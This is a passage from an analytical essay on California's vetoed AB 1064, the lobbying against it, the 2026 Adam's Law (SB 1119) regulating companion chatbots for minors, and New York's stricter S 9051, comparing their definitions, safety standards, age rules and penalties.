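But AB 1064's test covered everything the chatbot could foreseeably do, not only this answer. A watchdog group had already found chatbots giving children dangerous advice about eating disorders, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). The Legislature itself found that safety measures work less well when users express distress indirectly (findings reproduced by AGORA). A lenient court might have accepted a chatbot whose maker had tested it thoroughly and fixed the problems it found, but a strict court would have rejected nearly every general-purpose model. The coalition's doubt about compliance was therefore reasonable, even though its example is weak.

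A company with this doubt could still have kept its teenage users by turning off memory for minors, which would have taken the chatbot outside the definition. The coalition nearly conceded this when it wrote that most chatbots retain context "unless explicitly configured" not to. It might object that "prior interactions" includes earlier messages in the same conversation, which a chatbot needs to function. However, the definition also requires a "sustained humanlike relationship", which suggests memory across conversations. The 15-year-old could still have asked about weight loss or homework, but would have lost the personalized tutor that the coalition wanted to protect. This option is also a problem for the bill's supporters, because a chatbot without memory would have been exempt from all six of AB 1064's prohibitions and could have recommended a dangerous diet without violating it.

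The company could instead have kept the memory and restricted the subjects the chatbot could discuss. By the time of the veto, Meta said it was already blocking its chatbots from discussing disordered eating, suicide and self-harm with teenagers, and was directing teenagers to expert resources. Supporters could cite this as proof that a version for minors was practical. Restricting subjects would have reduced the legal risk but not removed it, because a teenager can ask about extreme dieting in terms that a filter does not recognize. It might also have denied the 15-year-old some useful advice.

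The remaining choice was to exclude minors, as the coalition predicted companies would. Civil penalties and possible punitive damages would have made this tempting, especially for a company that earns little from minors. Until 2027, however, a company that did not actually know a user's age could have left its chatbot unchanged. After that, switching off memory would probably have cost the maker of a general-purpose chatbot less than losing its teenage users.

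A total ban was therefore unlikely for general-purpose chatbots. Newsom's prediction was much more plausible for companion apps such as Character.AI, because an app that sells relationships cannot easily give up memory or emotional conversation. Bauer-Kahan told Axios that the bill would still have allowed educational tools and other beneficial uses. The bill's text supports this, although some of those tools would have had fewer features.

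### The lobbying campaign

Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed to see Governor Newsom side with Big Tech". Lima-Strong reported the day after the veto that TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had thanked Newsom. TechNet said the bill had threatened students' access to learning tools and even "potentially life-saving medical treatments", a claim that is hard to reconcile with a bill about companion chatbots for minors. Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Steyer added that Newsom had "clearly" been under tremendous pressure.

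Opponents of the bill spent fairly little on advertising. By late September, the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, had spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 digital ads about California politics. Over two dozen of them attacked AB 1064, warning that it would "hurt classrooms". TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on ads against the bill. Lima-Strong found these sums in Meta's library of political ads. TechNet and other groups also used social media ads to urge the public to ask Newsom to veto the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025).

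Companies and advocacy groups spent far more on lobbying. The half-year figures below come from Lima-Strong's review of state filings, except Meta's, which ArcaMax published. The full-year figures come from CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).

| Organization | January–June 2025 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $219,800 | at least $4.6 million |
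| Google | – | over $3.5 million |
| Anthropic | – | over $200,000 |
| OpenAI | – | over $155,000 |
| Chamber of Progress | nearly $200,000 | – |
| TechNet | nearly $200,000 | – |
| Common Sense Media | over $94,000 | – |
| CCIA | $60,000 | – |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | – |
| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 | – |

These totals cover many bills, and no figure exists for AB 1064 alone. Meta's spending still rose remarkably, and it spent more than $4.3 million of its total in the second half of the year, which included the final votes and the veto but also the months afterwards. Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) reports that Meta and Google both listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on. The industry's lobbying as a whole can fairly be called "multimillion-dollar", but it is unproven that the campaign against this bill cost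 that much.

In February 2026, Bauer-Kahan said that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session to keep AB 1064 from reaching the governor. The Daily Journal's reporter found the number hard to verify. The bill passed both houses.

Whether lobbying changed Newsom's decision can only be inferred. His message resembles the coalition's ban argument, which is consistent with the charge, but he may also have found the argument convincing. Meta made 34 donations to nonprofits in 2025, worth $1,245,000, at the request of California officials including Newsom. His spokesman, Izzy Gardon, told CalMatters that such payments "do not influence the governor". Supporters also had a connection to Newsom through his wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, who spoke alongside Bauer-Kahan at an August event hosted by Common Sense Media and called regulation "essential".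 Newsom did accept some regulation of the industry, signing Bauer-Kahan's bill requiring warning labels on social media.

Another possible explanation is that Newsom had settled on Padilla's approach in SB 243 before AB 1064 reached his desk. Padilla said he had worked "very collaboratively" with the governor's office on SB 243, and two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that the office had been consulted on the bill's late amendments. This would not rule out industry influence, because technology groups had helped to soften SB 243 as well.

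## What California enacted in 2026 and what it shows about the dispute

Adam's Law (SB 1119), the follow-up bill that Newsom had promised, became law on September 10, 2026. Named after Adam Raine, it covers more chatbots than AB 1064 would have and gives their operators many more duties. But it drops the "foreseeably capable" test behind the ban argument. Operators must take reasonable measures against harmful responses, but their chatbots may still be foreseeably capable of producing them.

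### From a ballot measure to a bill

In early 2026, Common Sense Media, AB 1064's sponsor, joined with OpenAI to propose a ballot measure on chatbots and children. The partnership was surprising because OpenAI belonged to TechNet and the Raines had sued it. Child-safety advocates and other groups opposed the measure in a March 18 open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California." Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure had "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the effort on hold, according to the July 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

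Two parallel bills then took up the measure's framework: AB 2023, by Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, and SB 1119, by Padilla. The legislators behind the two 2025 bills were now working on one proposal, and SB 1119 became law. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

The bill changed considerably over the summer. The version the Assembly committee analyzed in July included annual audits, punitive damages and a 12-hour deadline for warning parents of a substantial risk. Another version would have required operators to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, according to bill digests on a tracker run by CalMatters (2026). The signed law contains none of these provisions. Other amendments made the bill stricter. They added rules against simulated romance and required all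 push notifications to be off by default, whereas the July version had restricted them only at certain hours.

### What Adam's Law requires

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, operators will mostly rely on a signal from the user's device, because another California law requires operating systems to ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age bracket to apps. When the signal can't establish whether the user is a minor, as when someone uses a web browser, the operator must have "reasonably determined" that the user is not. AB 1064 would have used this standard from 2027. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the attorney general's proposed rules for the standard accept facial age estimation and government identification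 but not a user's own statement of their age.

An operator that admits minors must assess the risks a new or substantially modified chatbot poses to them before releasing it. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it finds, and it must publish a child safety policy.

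The operator also needs a protocol for crises. If it determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The operator can therefore choose the crisis line without alerting a parent, although *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that operators will have to alert parents. Once the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable. It must then keep the relevant chat records for at least three years, which should help families who sue.

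The default settings for minors are the most concrete part of the law:

- no memory of earlier conversations;
- no push notifications;
- at most one hour in a single session;
- at most two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots.

Only a parent using a linked account can change these settings. The rule on memory is looser for users aged 16 and 17. They can reopen saved conversations, and an operator may turn memory on for them by default if it has effective controls to keep its safety measures from degrading. The daily limit is fairly generous, since the average user of Character.AI's app spent less time than that talking to a chatbot.

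The law also lists 14 kinds of chatbot output that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. Some resemble items on AB 1064's list, such as encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or drug use. Others are new, including expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be human or capable of emotion, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and asking for money to keep the relationship going. Separate rules prohibit selling children's data and using personal information from their conversations to target advertising.

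Operators already on the market must have their first independent audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers most makers of dedicated companion apps, whose products prompted much of the concern in 2025.

Most of the other duties begin on July 1, 2027. Adam's Law also repeals SB 243's protections for known minors. The repeal has no delayed date, so it seems to take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the replacements. During those six months, neither law will require break reminders for minors or measures against sexual content, although SB 243's protocol on suicide and self-harm will remain in force. Nothing suggests that legislators intended this gap.

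### Wider coverage and a softer standard

| | AB 1064 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Chatbots that remember users, ask unprompted about emotions and sustain a personal dialogue | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship |
| Standard of conduct | Not foreseeably capable of six harmful behaviors | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of output, plus assessments, default limits and audits |
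| Sycophancy | Putting validation ahead of accuracy or safety | Excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context" |
| Age rule | Actual knowledge until 2027, then a reasonable determination that the user is an adult | Device signal or reasonable determination, unless everyone gets the child protections |
| Public enforcement | Attorney general; $25,000 per violation | Attorney general and some local prosecutors; up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |
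| Private lawsuits | For actual harm, with punitive damages | For actual harm, with no mention of punitive damages |

Adam's Law covers more products than AB 1064 would have because it uses SB 243's wider definition. A general-purpose chatbot that discusses a teenager's problems only after the teenager mentions them would have fallen outside AB 1064 but can fall under the new law. Chatbots that met AB 1064's definition would also meet this one, with small exceptions such as a chatbot that a college offers only for educational use. TechNet complained that the definition "scopes in general-purpose AI systems."

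Newsom's veto left unclear whether he objected to AB 1064's definition or its foreseeability test. He has now signed two laws with a wider definition, so the number of chatbots covered is very unlikely to have been his decisive objection. He more likely objected to the test. Under Adam's Law, a company whose safeguards sometimes fail still complies with the rule on outputs if its precautions were reasonable. "Reasonable" is also vague, but a company can defend itself with evidence of what it tested and fixed. However, the politics had also changed because OpenAI now supported the bill, and Newsom's signature alone doesn't show which change mattered more to him.

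The softer standard protects children less. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to starve herself even though its operator took sensible precautions, the operator has not violated the rule on outputs. AB 1064 might have held the operator responsible because the failure was foreseeable.

The new clause on sycophancy solves the coalition's Santa Claus problem, since a chatbot can tell a seven-year-old that Santa is real without flattering the child. But it doesn't cover much of what worried researchers, because a chatbot can endorse a user's bad behavior without praising them. The rule on sexual content is also narrower. AB 1064 covered all erotic interactions with a child, while Adam's Law refers to "obscene matter" and sexual abuse material. The new law's rule against romantic interest should cover some of the remaining role-play.

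Adam's Law sets smaller penalty amounts than AB 1064, but total penalties could be larger because the law explicitly bases them on the number of children affected. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million.

### OpenAI's support and the trade groups' objections

OpenAI argued against state regulation of AI in 2025. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, wrote that year in favor of a national approach and suggested he was sympathetic to a federal moratorium on state AI laws. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company instead negotiated over Adam's Law in 2026. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, worked with the bill's three authors, and a person familiar with the talks said they "occasionally got heightened." An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon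 were "equally involved." After the bill passed, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI was "happy to support" it.

The concession was probably smaller for OpenAI than for some competitors. In September 2025, the company had already announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts, turn off memory and receive alerts about acute distress. Adam's Law requires similar features from every operator that admits minors, but its time limits and audits go further than what OpenAI had announced. It isn't known which of the summer's amendments OpenAI asked for, because Forlini's source could not disclose the most contentious points.

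The trade groups were less accommodating. In July a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, with CCIA and TechNet among its members, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. It objected to the audits, the punitive damages and the definition of sycophancy, and argued that nobody could say what counts as severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child." TechNet added that the time limits made little sense for a 17-year-old using a general-purpose assistant for school, and that operators would have to follow overlapping rules under SB 243. The American Innovators Network, the startup coalition, said the audits would cost small companies too much.

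The final law addresses several of these objections. It leaves out punitive damages, replaces the definition of sycophancy, repeals some of the overlapping rules and delays audits for smaller companies. It keeps the time limits and still allows private lawsuits.

According to the Assembly committee's summary of the opposition, trade groups called the 2026 bill burdensome and vague. The summary does not include the earlier argument that companies would have to ban minors. If AB 1064's definition had been the main problem, trade groups should have repeated that argument, because the 2026 bill's definition is wider. Its absence is further evidence that the argument depended on the foreseeability test.

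The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective wanted a stricter law and asked legislators to adopt parts of a New York bill. The committee's staff also suggested considering the New York approach. The teachers' union CFT wanted a clear prohibition on simulated friendship. The final law restricts romance and emotional reliance but still allows a chatbot to act as a child's friend.

### Companies that barred minors anyway

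Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025, that it would bar minors, the outcome Newsom had wanted to avoid when he vetoed AB 1064. The company was facing lawsuits at the time, and SB 243 was about to take effect.

Character.AI's decision to end teenagers' access supports a narrow form of the claim that AB 1064 would have led to a ban. Under enough legal pressure, a company that offers companion chatbots may find it easier to exclude minors than to make its product safe for them. The decision also weakens the case for the veto, because these teenagers lost access even though the bill never became law. It is poor evidence about general-purpose chatbots, whose makers responded differently. OpenAI introduced parental controls, Google tightened its content rules for teenagers using Gemini, and Meta limited which chatbots teenagers could use and for how long. But none of these companies had to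 meet AB 1064's standard, so their decisions do not prove that they would have continued to serve minors under it.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, does not allow users under 18. Forlini wrote that for this reason it "was able to negotiate out of having to abide by the bill." That overstates the exemption. Any operator that excludes minors avoids most of the law's duties, but it must still establish its users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, and it faces penalties if it fails. Simply banning minors in the terms of service is unlikely to meet these requirements.

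Adam's Law also gives companies a reason to exclude minors, especially small companies that would spend more on risk assessments and parental controls than they earn from teenage users. The incentive is weaker than under AB 1064 because Adam's Law gives companies that want to keep these users a realistic way to comply.

### New York's stricter law

New York took an approach closer to AB 1064. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed S 9051 with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. According to the California committee's analysis, the bill builds on AB 1064's language. New York's legislature passed it in June 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, in the last week of her reelection campaign. It takes effect January 1, 2027.

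The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system that gives users "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, which is wider than either California definition. It exempts research and technical tools only if they cannot respond on other subjects, so it almost certainly covers ChatGPT and Gemini.

Operators may not provide 12 kinds of "unsafe" features to minors, or to anyone whose age they have not checked. Two of these features come from AB 1064's definition of a companion chatbot: asking unprompted questions about emotions, and using personal information from earlier sessions. AB 1064 would have allowed a chatbot to do both with a child if it passed the safety test. New York prohibits both outright. A chatbot also may not:

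- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions;
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- present responses as its own opinions;
- engage in flattery or sycophancy;
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating;
- encourage the user to keep their conversations secret;
- produce sexually explicit content.

The law has no defense for companies that took reasonable measures. It applies to features that generate such outputs "at any point" in an interaction, so on a literal reading a single flattering remark to a teenager could violate it. A court might avoid that result by stressing the words "design features," which suggest something a company built into the product. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the same figure as in AB 1064, and can also seek the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained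 data. This law has no private right of action.

Opponents repeated the ban argument. In May The Business Council, the state's main business lobby, wrote in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) that an earlier version "would effectively ban minors" from essential tools. In a July 1 letter asking Hochul for a veto, CCIA (2026) called the bill an "unworkable ban" that would eliminate personalized AI tutoring, and proposed protecting only children under 13. As in 2025, CCIA partly addressed old wording. It objected to a vague clause against putting flattery ahead of a user's safety, but the bill Hochul signed prohibits flattery even when safety is not at stake. The tutoring objection has some merit, because the law restricts the use of "matters personal to the user" without defining them. An AI tutor could probably remember that a student struggles with fractions, but perhaps not that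 the student panics before tests.

Steyer called New York's bill "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country," according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). In a statement from The Tech Oversight Project (2026), Haworth, who had withdrawn her group's support from SB 243, praised the bill because the industry had not written it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, was more cautious, telling LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

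New York's law will test Newsom's prediction of a total ban for minors under AB 1064. Companies can't comply in New York just by turning off memory for minors, because even a chatbot without memory must never flatter them or claim to have feelings. Companies with general-purpose chatbots so have more reason to exclude minors there than they would have had in California. If they keep their teenage users in New York after January 1, Newsom's prediction will look badly overstated. Excluding those users would be weaker evidence for his view, because New York's law is stricter than AB 1064.
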